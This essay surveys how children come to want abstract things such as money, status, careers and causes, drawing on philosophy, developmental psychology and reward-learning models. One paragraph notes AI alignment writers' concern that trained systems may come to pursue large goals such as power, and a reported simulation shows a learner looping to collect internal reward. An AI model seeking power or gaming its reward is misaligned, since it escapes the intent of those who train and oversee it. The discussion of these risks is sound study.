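# How children acquire goals defined over abstract concepts

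## What it takes to want money, status, a career or a cause

Adults organise much of their lives around goals that no infant has, such as getting rich, being respected, becoming a surgeon or bringing down a government. These goals are about abstract things. Nobody can touch wealth in general, a rank or a future career, and a child has to learn that such things exist before anyone would say she wants them. Developmental psychologists and philosophers disagree about how children acquire these goals. Some trace them step by step to wants observable in small children. Others hold that there is no earlier want to trace, because the goal begins when the child acquires the concept.

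A girl's interest in money can change as she grows up. As a toddler she likes coins because they shine and rattle in a tin, and she would like bottle tops nearly as much. At five she wants a coin because the woman in the shop will give her sweets for it. At ten she saves her pocket money in a box for months, sometimes for a bicycle and sometimes for nothing in particular. As an adult she wants to be rich, and has chosen her job and city accordingly. In some sense she has wanted money at all four ages. To say when she first had a goal about money, we have to decide what a goal is and what makes it about money rather than sweets.

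### Goals, concepts and proxies

A goal is an outcome that a person represents, plans towards and will change methods to reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar idea in the most widely held family of theories, which hold that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. For example, a five-year-old whose goal is to buy something will try the kiosk if the shop is shut. A habit is different because a familiar cue triggers it whether or not the person still values the result. A reaction, such as grabbing at something shiny, also differs from a goal.

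Psychologists can test whether children too young to interview are acting for an outcome or out of habit. In *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) had 42 three- and four-year-olds use a touch screen with two butterfly icons, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters then played one cartoon's three clips five times so that the children would tire of it. For the next minute, touching the icons played nothing, so the children had to rely on their memory of what each icon did and on what they now wanted to see. Children who had trained with both icons on the screen, and so could choose between them, favoured the icon for the fresh cartoon. Children who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference. Preschoolers can therefore act for the sake of an outcome, but they can also perform much the same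 action without one in mind, depending on how they learned it. Similarly, a ten-year-old who drops coins into a box every Saturday may be pursuing a goal or only repeating a habit, and watching her isn't enough to tell which.

A concept is a mental representation that lets a person pick out a kind of thing and reason about it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, distinguishes the concept from the information a person holds about the thing. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in a muscle is wrong about the disease but still has a concept that refers to it. By that standard, a five-year-old may already have a concept of money, even if her information about money is very poor. King, Emery and colleagues (2025) report in *The Development of Socioeconomic Cognition in Childhood* that preschool children will say that a hundred pennies are worth more than a dollar because there are more of them,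 or that an adult who runs short of money can just ask the bank for more. Anyone who claims that a child needs the concept of money to have money as a goal therefore has to list what she must know to have the concept. Without that list, they can always change the date at which they say she acquired the concept to match when she started wanting money.

A proxy is something simple, such as coins or winning a game, that a child wants early on and that tends to go along with the abstract thing she wants later. Calling it a proxy does not imply that the later desire developed from the earlier one. A toddler's coins are a proxy for money even if her pleasure in them has nothing to do with what she wants thirty years later.

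### Wanting money and wanting it as money

The toddler wants a thing that happens to be money. Philosophers call this a *de re* desire, a desire about the thing itself. The adult wants money as money and would be just as pleased with a bank transfer. This is a *de dicto* desire, in which the person wants something under a description, here "money". Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, argues that there is a third kind of desire between these two. In his example, a man tastes a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce and from then on craves any burger made that way. Those ingredients make it a Big Kahuna burger, but the man lacks that concept. He wants that kind of burger, for the features that make it that kind, rather than any particular burger. Howard grants that his conditions for this sort of desire are controversial.

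Applied to money, the idea fits a child who has noticed that shops hand things over for coins, notes and her father's card, and who now wants whatever works like that. She could not explain what money is, but if she saw a strange plastic token work at the till, she would want tokens too, unlike the toddler. This gives a more exact answer to the case of the four ages. The toddler has no goal about money. The five-year-old wants the coin only to get sweets, so a free bag of sweets would end her interest in it. At ten, saving for a bicycle takes months of planning but may still be a goal about a bicycle. Saving for nothing in particular is harder to explain unless she understands that money will buy things she has not yet thought of, though she might also just like having a full money box.

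### What each of the four goals requires

Economists define money as whatever people use to trade, store value and measure value. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, tested how far ordinary adults think this way, using stories such as one in which American society collapses and the survivors trade in shells or cigarettes. Participants called the shells and cigarettes money only while people were using them as currency. But they disagreed about the now worthless dollar bills, which many fully accepted as money and others fully rejected. Many adults would fail a test based on the economists' definition, so it is too strict for a ten-year-old. A fairer minimum is understanding that people accept money because others will accept it from them, and that it buys nearly anything.

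Wanting to be rich takes more than knowing how to use money. King and colleagues order children's economic thinking from concrete to abstract: money as currency, wealth as something people hold in different amounts, wealth as part of who one is, and wealth as a source of inequality in society. A person who wants to be rich has to see that people differ in wealth and place herself among them, and a child could be quick at making change without doing either.

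Status is a person's standing in a group, and it comes in two forms. Dominance is standing that others concede out of fear, because the person can harm them. Prestige is standing that they grant freely, usually to someone with skill or knowledge they value. *The evolution of prestige* (2001) explains prestige by the needs of learners, who benefit from copying the most successful people around them and flatter those people to stay close to them. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (2025), Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities whom they respected, feared and trusted. The participants then played games in which they could give money to neighbours they knew, take it from them, or punish them by paying to reduce it. People with prestige had more friends, were trusted more, received more money, and lost less to taking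 and punishment. People seen as dominant also had more friends and received more, but their neighbours distrusted them and singled them out for taking and punishment. These results link reputation to treatment but don't show what anyone in the villages was aiming for.

Seeking dominance and seeking prestige also require a child to represent different things. To seek dominance, she needs to expect that another child will give way. She can shove her way to the front of the line for the slide without any idea of a rank order, but then she is behaving dominantly without having status as her goal. To seek prestige, she has to represent what other people think of her and want their regard to be sincere. For either goal to be about rank, she needs some idea of an order in which others could place her higher or lower.

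A career is a role that extends into a person's own future. Guala and colleagues note that a person is a banker because of the position she occupies, not because of anything deep inside her, just as a dollar bill is money because of the position it occupies. A four-year-old who says she wants to be a firefighter may just want the helmet and the siren, which she could have now. To want the career, she has to understand that the role exists apart from whoever holds it, that people enter it by steps such as training and being hired, and that the woman doing the job in twenty years will be herself.

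To want a political or moral cause, a person must be able to imagine society arranged differently. Noticing that some families have less and feeling sorry for them doesn't require this. King and colleagues distinguish explanations of inequality that point to individual effort or ability from those that point to forces outside the individual. Someone who has only the first kind can want poor people to work harder but is unlikely to want to change the rules. Behavior is weak evidence that someone wants a cause, since a boy who joins a march because his friends are going does what a supporter would do but may not care about the cause.

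Many interview studies of these ideas use the stages described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In his account, children under about seven judge by how things look, which is why King and colleagues call it a Piagetian mistake to think a nickel is worth more than the smaller dime. The stage of concrete operations lasts from roughly seven to eleven. An operation is an action that the child can carry out and reverse in her head. For example, she knows that water poured from a wide glass into a narrow one is still the same amount, because she could pour it back. At this stage she can also sort and rank things if they are in front of her or easy to picture. Formal operations begin at eleven or twelve and apply to statements and possibilities. An adolescent who is asked what governs the speed of a pendulum can list the possible factors (length of string, weight, strength of push) and vary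 one while holding the others still. Giving correct change seems to need concrete operations, while imagining a country without private property seems to need formal ones. Later researchers found that the ages vary with the task and with schooling, and that many adults fail the formal tasks, so the stages are more useful for describing kinds of reasoning than for predicting the age at which they appear.

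### Three accounts and how to tell them apart

On the gradual account, an adult goal develops continuously out of earlier, observable wants. The girl's wish to be rich is her wish for sweets, gradually widened as she found that coins also brought toys, outings and her friends' envy. The account is false if people who showed none of the early wants end up with the goal as often, and as strongly, as people who did. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire (also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) fits the gradual account fairly well. It holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward, and such learning usually happens in small steps. But because the theory requires a representation, it implies that a child who cannot yet represent money cannot yet desire it.

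According to the concept-gated account, a person cannot have a goal until they have the concept it is about, and the goal is then new, in the sense that its strength and direction owe little to what the person wanted before. The first claim is true by definition, since nobody can want money as money without some concept of money. The second claim could be false, and a strong link between a child's early wants and the later goal would count against it. Howard's argument also allows for a child who pursues whatever shops accept for years before she can reason about money. Such a child would count against the claim too, because she would have most of the goal before she had the concept.

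According to the mixed account, an older motive takes a new object once a person has learned a new concept. Suppose the girl always wanted to come out ahead of her brothers. She wanted a bigger slice of cake than theirs at five, and she wants a bigger salary than theirs at thirty-five. Anyone can find an older motive for a goal once the outcome is known, so researchers have to name the motive and measure it before children learn the concept. If that measure doesn't predict who takes up the new object, the mixed account is wrong about that goal.

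Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, became interested in how children acquire such goals because developers train systems on fairly small tasks but worry that the systems will pursue large goals, such as power. Human childhood is the best-documented case of a mind that starts with simple rewards and ends with ambitions on that scale. If large goals grow gradually, weaker systems should show the beginnings of them. But early tests may find nothing if goals depend on concepts and widen as the concepts do.

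| Test | Gradual account | Concept-gated account | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, the wanting or the concept? | The wanting | The concept | The older motive, then the concept, then the new object |
| Is onset smooth or sudden? | Smooth | Sudden, soon after the concept | The motive is steady; its object changes suddenly |
| Does early behaviour predict the later goal? | Yes, including the particular early want | Hardly, once background and ability are allowed for | Yes for the general motive, weakly for its early objects |
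| Does teaching the concept produce the goal? | Little change | Yes, in children who lacked the concept | Only where the older motive is already strong |
| Does the goal survive loss of its first payoff? | It weakens, unless other payoffs have joined the first | Yes, since it never rested on that payoff | Yes, as long as it still serves the older motive |

Some of these tests are easy to misread. If a hundred children each acquire a goal suddenly but at different ages, the group average will rise gradually, so studies of onset have to follow individual children. Interviews can make onset look sudden when it wasn't, because a child who has just learned the word "career" may report an ambition she has had for a year. Early behaviour can predict a later goal because the behaviour developed into the goal, or because the same parents and genes influenced both.

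The test of lost payoff uses the same logic as the cartoon experiment. Suppose a dentist forbids the five-year-old sweets. If she stops caring about coins, she wanted them only as a means to sweets. If she still wants them, she may be acting from habit, she may have come to like coins for themselves, or she may now want what they can buy in general. Giving her a free choice, as Klossek and colleagues did with the children they tested, would help rule out habit. The experimenter could separate the other two explanations by offering her a choice between a handful of coins and a single banknote that buys more.

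## Theories in which adult goals grow out of earlier wants

### The love of money

Some of the earliest versions of the gradual account came from British philosophers who wanted to explain misers. Nobody is born wanting money, yet some people want it more than anything it could buy them. John Gay, a country pastor remembered for a single dissertation (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*), proposed an explanation in 1731. In his account, people first notice that money brings them advantages. They start to enjoy having it, so they want it, work to get it and then want to keep it. Eventually they connect money directly with happiness, and a miser can enjoy having money he never means to spend. Gay thought people came to love virtue in much the same way.

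The physician David Hartley made association the central principle of a theory of mind in *Observations on Man* (1749). He held that experiences that keep occurring together become linked and may fuse. The Monthly Repository's *Hartley's Rule of Life* (1828) applied the idea to small children, who get nearly all their pleasures from parents and companions and soon connect the pleasures with those people. Hartley similarly explained the love of money by its association with the pleasures it had bought. He also thought that one adult pursuit leads to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* describes someone who lives for ambition, finds that it brings discontent as well as satisfaction, and turns to self-interest. When self-interest disappoints him too, he may turn to sympathy with others. This account differs from Gay's in that a person can come to care about others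 because his earlier goals did not satisfy him.

John Stuart Mill, who studied Hartley's book, gave the best-known version of the argument. He argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and the miser looked like a counterexample. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill replied that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, then come to want it for itself because it is associated with so many satisfactions. It has then become "part of the end". Mill compared this to the love of music. Listening is part of a music lover's happiness, rather than a means to it. In the same way, the miser is happy just to have the money and unhappy if he fails to get it.

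G. E. Moore attacked this step in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if people want money for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they want, and calling money a part of happiness doesn't remove the contradiction. Moore may well be right, but he was objecting to Mill's claim about what is good. His objection doesn't refute the psychological claim that a means can turn into an end, and his argument relies on that claim.

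Mill also thought that power and fame give some immediate pleasure, which money does not, although they attract people mostly because they help them get other things they want. If so, children should show some liking for status before they learn what it is good for, but no such liking for money. He also noticed that the desire to possess money often keeps growing as the desires it used to serve fade. An old man who has lost his appetite for food, travel and company may care more about his savings than he did at thirty.

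### A coin and a sweet

Psychologists later studied association in the laboratory, where they call a thing that has become rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer. They can train a chimpanzee, for example, to work for tokens that it swaps for food. A simple rule describes how such a thing gains value:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the learner currently gives the thing, r is the reward that follows it on this occasion, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the learner's surprise. V goes up when the reward is better than expected and down when it is worse, in each case by a fraction α of the difference.

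Suppose that for the five-year-old who swaps coins for sweets, a sweet is worth 1, a coin starts at 0, and her learning rate is 0.5. The first exchange raises the coin's value to 0.5. The second raises it by half of the remaining gap, to 0.75, and the third to 0.875. Then the shop stops selling sweets. The next coin brings nothing, so the value falls to about 0.44, and the one after that lowers it to 0.22. After seven such coins it is below 0.01. A lower learning rate would slow both the rise and the decline, but the value would still approach zero.

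This is a problem for Gay and Mill. If the want rested on association alone, it should fade once the payoff ends, and Mill's old man should be losing interest in his savings. The number of things money buys could explain why the want lasts in most adults, though not in a miser who no longer enjoys any of them. Suppose the girl spends half her coins on sweets and half on stickers, which are also worth 1 to her. If the sweets disappear and she keeps trying to buy both, the value of a coin will hover around 0.5. An adult's money has thousands of uses, so losing any one of them would hardly lower its value.

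The rule also leaves open what counts as an occasion. A coin clearly brings nothing when a shopkeeper refuses it. It also brings nothing while it lies in a box, but then the owner hasn't tried to spend it, and it isn't obvious that its value should fall. If only failed purchases count, a man who never spends could keep his love of money indefinitely.

A value learned in this way can also survive a change in the payoff itself. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them ill. In the final test, the rats repeatedly pressed a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They could hardly have wanted the cue as a means to a drink that now repelled them. The rule explains this because the cue's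 value changes only when something follows the cue, so putting the rats off the drink does not change that value.

The same reasoning complicates the case of the dentist who forbids sweets. On the morning after the ban, a coin is still worth 0.875 to the girl, so reaching for one doesn't show that she understands what money can do in general. Her behaviour counts against simple association only if she keeps wanting coins through many days when they bring her nothing.

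### Motives that outlive their causes

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought lasting wants were everywhere in adult life and that the theories of his day couldn't account for them. William McDougall, for instance, derived all motives from a short list of instincts, so that a collector, a philanthropist and a mother were all driven by the parental instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) proposed instead that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then run independently of them. He compared this to a tree, which grows from a seed but no longer depends on it for food.

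Most of his examples come from ordinary life. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea, perhaps more than before. A businessman who has long had enough money works himself into ill health for the sake of his plans. A student takes a course because it is compulsory or because his parents approve, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A young mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the neighbours and the law, but comes to love him through caring for him. Decades later, when he has disgraced her, she stands by him even when the neighbours criticise her for it.

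Allport agreed with the gradual account that every adult purpose can be traced back to infancy, but he wrote that whatever bond remains "is historical, not functional". So a goal could have grown step by step out of a want for sweets and still persist when there are no more sweets. If he was right, removing the original reward is a poor test of where a goal came from, and researchers would have to rely on whether the early want predicts the later goal.

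Allport's experimental evidence is weaker than his anecdotes. He cited rats that kept to a long route after learning a short one, rats that performed a trained habit when already full, and molluscs that kept burrowing in time with the tide for several days in a laboratory without tides. The animals' persistence doesn't show that they still wanted anything, and the same is true of some of the preschoolers in Klossek and colleagues' cartoon experiment. Some of Allport's human cases have the same weakness. He mentions factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew a special incentive, but he himself calls this a habit.

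He also conceded that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows it, but he pointed out that phobias can last a lifetime after a single shock. However, a man once terrified by a locomotive avoids locomotives, so he never has the harmless encounters that would reduce his fear. People who want something usually go after it and find out whether it is still rewarding. The explanation therefore works for fears and possibly for hoarding, but not for the banker who misses the sea.

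Critics complained that functional autonomy only names the fact. Saying that the banker's motive has become autonomous just restates that he longs for the sea although he no longer earns his living there. The theory also needs to explain why he misses the sea and not the ship's biscuits, since both went along with his wages. McDougall had raised a similar difficulty. If a means can turn into a motive, practice ought to make people increasingly want to walk and dress for their own sake, and it doesn't. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while it is imperfect. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a new driver drives for the sake of driving, but both lose interest in the activity itself once it is automatic. Art, science, religion and love are never finished, so they keep people at work. This predicts which means will become ends, and it fits money, since a person can always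 have more. It can't be the whole answer, because laundry is never finished either, and people don't usually come to want to do it for its own sake.

### Taking over other people's reasons

The early wants in these theories are mostly for things like food, but adults also tell children what to value. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who founded self-determination theory, describe how someone can take over a value that at first comes entirely from outside. They distinguish four kinds of regulation. In external regulation, a girl whose father wants her to save puts coins in the box because he adds one for every coin she saves. In introjected regulation, she saves to avoid guilt or to feel proud of herself, having taken in the demand without agreeing with it. In identified regulation, she saves because she thinks it is worthwhile, say because she wants to be independent one day.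 In integrated regulation, saving also fits with her other values and her picture of herself. She is still saving for what it brings, so Deci and Ryan distinguish this from intrinsic motivation, in which someone does an activity simply because they enjoy it.

Deci and Ryan arrange the four by how far a person has made the value her own, but they don't claim that every child passes through them in order. They think a person makes a value her own when she has support for three basic needs: to feel that her actions are her own, to feel competent and to feel close to others. A father who explains why he saves and leaves his daughter some choice should therefore have more success in teaching her to value saving than one who pays and threatens her.

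By the update rule, the more a father pays his daughter to save, the more she should value saving. When the payments stop, that value should gradually return to its starting level but not fall below it. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a different pattern in 1973, when they promised some preschoolers who liked drawing that they would get a certificate for it. One to two weeks later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one. The promise seems to have changed why the children thought they were drawing. A theory based only on amounts of reward can't easily describe that change.

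Concepts also play a larger role in Deci and Ryan's sequence than they do in association. A four-year-old can feel guilty about an empty money box without any idea of being independent, but she needs that idea to think saving is worthwhile because it will make her independent. The later kinds of regulation fit the mixed account at least as well as the gradual one, because the child keeps an old need for competence or closeness and finds new goals that serve it.

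### Two recent models

Neither Allport nor Deci and Ryan specified a mechanism in enough detail to simulate. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated one in *Value Internalization*. Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and an ordinary learner soon stops reaching the square. This is the fading sum again, and stopping is sensible because moving now brings only penalties.

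The second learner has an additional network that learns to predict, from the situation and the action, how much the caregiver would pay. Once the caregiver is gone, this network supplies the reward itself. The learner's total reward is

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

where R_e is what the environment gives (here only the cost of moving), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal one. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the internal reward takes over exactly when the social one stops. With this addition the learner went on reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

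Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained learners in grids with one obstacle and then let them practise alone in grids with five. Those with the internal reward did better than learners that could learn nothing further, and about as well as learners that still received the caregiver's reward. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second character reached the green square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the character's way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had left. But when the researchers gave the internal network only a twelfth of the usual training, the learner collected more and more internal reward by going round in loops, and reached the green square less often. They suggest from results like these that a young animal or child is ready for independence when the burden on the caregiver of giving more feedback would outweigh the improvement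 in its internal rewards.

The simulation answers the fading sum more definitely than Allport did, but the researchers built in much of the answer. They train the internal network only on rewards given while the caregiver was present, which P marks, so the learner never treats the caregiver's absence as evidence that the green square has become worthless. A child has to work out for herself whether nobody praised her because nobody was watching or because nobody cares any more. The simulation shows that a value can persist if the learner makes this distinction, but not that children make it.

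Rigoli and Lennon offer a verbal framework, without a simulation or new data. They distinguish knowledge of what leads to what, such as knowing that opening the fridge leads to chocolate, from knowledge of how good each outcome is in itself. They want to explain how people acquire the second kind, so they set aside everything that people want only as a means. In their account, evolution supplies some ends, such as food and avoiding pain, and people learn others in two ways.

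One way children can acquire new goals is through conditioned reinforcement, which also works when they only watch someone else being rewarded. Rigoli and Lennon review an experiment in which some children performed an action, saw a visual cue and then received a reward, while others only watched this happen to another child. Both groups were later more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue, even with no reward. Another way is imitation. Children aged three to five at first performed no better when working for a plastic disc than when working without one. After they saw other children receiving discs, the disc did improve their performance, although they hadn't been able to see what the other children did to get them. Rigoli and Lennon take this to mean that the children had inferred what their peers wanted and had come to want it too. The children may also have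 guessed that discs were useful for something, in which case they wanted the disc as a means to something else.

The framework links these two kinds of learning to the structure of society, which determines what people experience alongside pleasure and pain. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience came to value obedience. Some historians think peasants began to covet freedom after the Black Death because labour was scarce and they could bargain with their landlords. Imitation slows such changes because most people still hold the old values. It can also keep a ritual or taboo alive long after the original reward has gone. The framework can therefore explain why a whole community's values persist without that reward, but it is less able to explain a miser whose neighbours all spend freely.

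Rigoli and Lennon say that nobody yet knows when imitating an admired person produces a new end. This gap matters particularly for status. Someone who copies the haircut of a person he admires may have come to like the haircut, or he may want to be admired himself. The same doubt applies to a teenager who takes up the career or the politics of someone she looks up to.

### Chess for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a case in which a child's goal changes. He wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but loves sweets. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of sweets a week for playing and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and MacIntyre plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will come to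 value what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination. Cheating would then make no sense, because it would get him the sweets without the things he had come to value in chess.

The example is useful because it shows what someone would see if the goal had changed. Unlike the miser, who goes on wanting the same coins for a different reason, the chess player wants something he couldn't have wanted before he learned some chess. The sweets gave him a reason to play, but they had nothing to do with what he came to value in the game. A defender of the gradual account can point out that every step was small and followed from the last. A defender of the concept-gated account can reply that the sweets mattered only because they kept the child playing long enough to learn what chess is.

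### What the reward was for

MacIntyre's child might also have come to want victory, or the company of an attentive adult, because these accompanied the sweets just as chess did. This is the main objection to all the theories that start from reward. The girl's coins were shiny, they bought things, they made her richer than her brother, and her parents seemed calmer when there was money in the house. A reward attached to the coins doesn't determine whether her later goal will be about coins, spending, wealth or security. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem in their simulation. If the caregiver rewarded the learner for moving the boulder, which is when a real parent would probably say "well done", the learner would learn that the goal is to move boulders rather than to help, unless it could also interpret the praise.

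The usual reply is that later experience resolves this, as the version of the update rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 shows. In their version, each feature of a thing has its own value. The learner adds these values to predict the reward, then uses the same error to update the value of every feature present. Suppose the girl notices that a coin is shiny and that shopkeepers accept it, and she learns at a rate of 0.5 as before. The first sweet leaves each feature at 0.5. Together they correctly predict a reward of 1, so she learns nothing from spending more coins. Then she tries a shiny token from a board game, and the shopkeeper refuses it. She expected 0.5 and got 0, so the value of shininess drops to 0.25. When a dull banknote buys a sweet, she expected 0.5 and got 1, so the value of being accepted rises to 0.75. After another token and another note, the two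 values are 0.125 and 0.875. She now wants whatever shops accept, much as the man in Howard's example wants any burger made in a certain way, without having been taught a definition of money.

This reply works only if the child meets cases in which the features lead to different results. A girl from a comfortable family may never meet a case in which being rich and being safe lead to different things, and then her rewards fit both goals equally well. The reply also works only for features she can already represent. Halpern and Lotem (2021), in *The brain as a probabilistic transducer*, a theoretical model of the brain as a network that learns by association, suggest that any representation a person has learned can become a goal. In their view, even a goal like writing a novel has to develop through some link with biological reward. A child might first discover, for example, that people like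 her stories. They define a goal as anything in the network that sets off action when it becomes active, so a bird that approaches a brown grain already has one. Even under this loose definition, the shopkeeper's sweets can't teach the girl to want to be rich before she can represent being richer than other people.

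## Theories in which new concepts bring new goals

### Ideals that a child cannot feel

Small children can't represent many things, such as being richer than other people, and some psychologists think that adult goals begin only when children can represent such things. The best-known version of this view is in Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder's *The Growth of Logical Thinking from Childhood to Adolescence* (1958). Most of the book is about how children reason about things such as pendulums and balances, but the last chapter is about how the new kind of reasoning affects an adolescent's life. Piaget and Inhelder wrote that ideals such as humanity, social justice and freedom of conscience deeply influence adolescents' feelings, but that children, apart from occasional glimpses, can neither understand these ideals nor feel them.

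Piaget and Inhelder also made a stronger claim, that a ten-year-old's social feelings are all about particular people. She loves her mother, resents her brother and is furious with a friend who takes more than his share. In their view, she does not yet mind how society is arranged, even in a way she can't put into words. They thought feelings about ideas come later, when she can reason about how things might be as well as how they are.

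Piaget and Inhelder said much the same about careers. While a ten-year-old can plan a Saturday, adolescents plan their lives, and often how to reform the society they are about to join. These plans tend to be grandiose because adolescents overestimate what ideas can achieve by themselves. Piaget and Inhelder thought that starting a real job usually corrected this overestimate.

Their chapter is still compatible with the mixed account. They contrasted social justice with justice between individuals, which they said children feel deeply. The girl's fury at her friend could therefore be the older motive that later attaches to unequal incomes. They also suspected that the age at which formal reasoning appears depends partly on schooling and the demands of adult society. If the prospect of adult work helps the reasoning develop, some of the desire may come before the concepts. They also had much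 less evidence about ideals than about pendulums, since they had no comparable experiments on what children feel.

### Interests that die

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1931), in the textbook *Adolescent Pedagogy*, also thought that adolescents acquire new goals. The chapter on interests, reprinted in Vygotsky's *Детская психология* (1984), begins with a dispute about where interests come from. The American psychologist Robert Woodworth held that a skill becomes a motive in its own right once a person is fairly good at it but before it is automatic, which is close to Allport's later view. McDougall answered that skills do not motivate people by themselves. If you recite the alphabet and stop halfway, you feel an urge to finish, but not if you were reciting it to find the position of the letter where you stopped. McDougall argued that because the habit is the same both times, the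 urge must come from the purpose. McDougall also persuaded two boys to dig up a tree stump by appealing to their pride and making them compete. They became so absorbed that they seemed to have acquired a love of the work, but they lost interest once their pride and rivalry were satisfied.

Vygotsky agreed with McDougall that habits don't supply their own motives, but he rejected the idea that every interest comes down to an instinct. He argued that this idea would limit each generation to the same drives and couldn't explain how people come to want things that no animal wants. He preferred Kurt Lewin's theory that interests develop. In one of Lewin's examples, a small child enjoys throwing things, later pushes them behind a cupboard, and later still likes to hide himself. His lies may also be partly a kind of hiding. Lewin thought new needs grow out of old ones and work in a similar way,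 but are distinct from them.

But Lewin also compared this development to the growth of an egg, and Vygotsky thought the comparison left out history. He cited Friedrich Engels, who argued that romantic love between two individuals first appeared in the Middle Ages, although sexual desire is far older. If Engels was right, people get some of their desires, as well as the means of satisfying them, from their society.

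Vygotsky's main evidence came from early adolescence. He compared this period to a chrysalis turning into a butterfly, in which the old form has to die as the new one develops. Children lose their old interests but keep their skills. For example, a boy who has drawn well since he was eight can still draw at thirteen, but he no longer wants to. Vygotsky also reported that adolescents often get worse at creative schoolwork, while their mechanical schoolwork hardly changes. This counts against Woodworth's view, because interests that came from skills should last about as long as the skills do.

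The evidence for a general collapse of interests is weaker. The Soviet psychologist P. L. Zagorovsky observed 274 pupils aged eleven and a half to sixteen for a school year. Of these, 52 (19 per cent) clearly went through what psychologists called the negative phase. They dropped work they had enjoyed, broke with friends and often said they hadn't done their homework because they didn't feel like it. Another researcher whom Vygotsky cites thought that every normal adolescent passes through this phase. Zagorovsky's figures hardly establish that, though he could have missed pupils who went through it before or after his year of observation.

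According to the psychologist Wilhelm Peters, adolescents then take up many new interests, romantic at first, and gradually settle on a practical one, usually connected with their chosen path in life. Peters thought that early work and hard conditions cut this period short for working-class adolescents, who were still children at fourteen and already adults at eighteen. So the range of goals a person tries out may depend on money and time as well as what she can understand. Vygotsky also tied the timing of the whole change to puberty, so in his theory new goals can't depend on concepts alone.

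The gradual account has more trouble explaining the loss of an interest than a change in one. If a girl tires of her shell collection at twelve, cares about nothing much for a year and then discovers politics, her new interest doesn't look like a broader form of the old one. However, Lewin's example of the hiding child is a reason not to conclude too much from this, since one disposition can show itself in behaviour that looks quite different.

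### Using the word before having the concept

Vygotsky's *The development of thinking and concept formation in adolescence*, another chapter of the textbook, argues that the new interests needed new concepts because some contents require a particular form of thinking. A three-year-old can't take in algebra with the kind of thinking she already has, and Vygotsky thought the same was true of the social sciences and political ideology. Adolescents can enter these fields, he argued, because they have learned to think in concepts. He was responding to the psychologist Charlotte Bühler, who held that a three-year-old already has all the basic operations of thought and that adolescents mainly apply them to new material. Vygotsky complained that this treats the mind like a vessel that stays the same whatever someone pours into it.

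The German psychologist Narziss Ach found a way to study concepts as people form them. He used nonsense words for unfamiliar combinations of features, such as "gazun" for things that are both big and heavy and "fal" for things that are small and light, and people had to work out the meanings by using the words. Rimat later used a modified version of the method and found that children became much better at forming such concepts independently only from about the age of twelve. Younger children understood the task and wanted to solve it, but this wasn't enough for them to form the concepts as well as older children did.

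Vygotsky's student Leonid Sakharov reversed the procedure by starting with blocks and asking children to guess which of them shared a nonsense name. The youngest put blocks together in arbitrary heaps, and somewhat older children matched them by visible resemblances. Some of these children produced the same groups as an adult without understanding the rule. Vygotsky called this a pseudo-concept. It lets a child and an adult communicate because they use the word for the same things, even though they think about those things differently. Adolescents can still define abstract words very concretely. In their introduction to *L. S. Vygotsky's Pedological Works, Volume 4* (2024), the translators David Kellogg and Nikolai Veresov give the example of a definition of love as wanting to get married, sitting with a girl and proposing to her.

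A pseudo-concept can make a child's goal look more adult than it is. Suppose a nine-year-old says she wants to be a lawyer, but she thinks a lawyer is somebody who wears a gown and argues in court. She and her mother agree about which of their neighbours are lawyers, so her mother may reasonably think she wants a legal career. But the girl may only want to wear a gown and argue, like the four-year-old who wants a firefighter's helmet.

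Vygotsky's standard for having a concept is high, though. Under Shea's distinction between a concept and the information attached to it, the nine-year-old could have the concept of a lawyer with very little information attached. By that lower standard, children could form goals that depend on such concepts years earlier. Rimat's age of twelve comes from a task with made-up words, so it can't be taken as the age at which children can first want a career.

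### How a concept can be new

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anybody can learn a really new concept. If learning a concept means guessing what it is and testing the guess, the girl must already be able to think about having much more money than most people to test whether that is what "rich" means. She then learns only a word for a thought she could already have. If Fodor is right, she never needs a really new concept to form a goal, although she may first need to combine concepts she already has.

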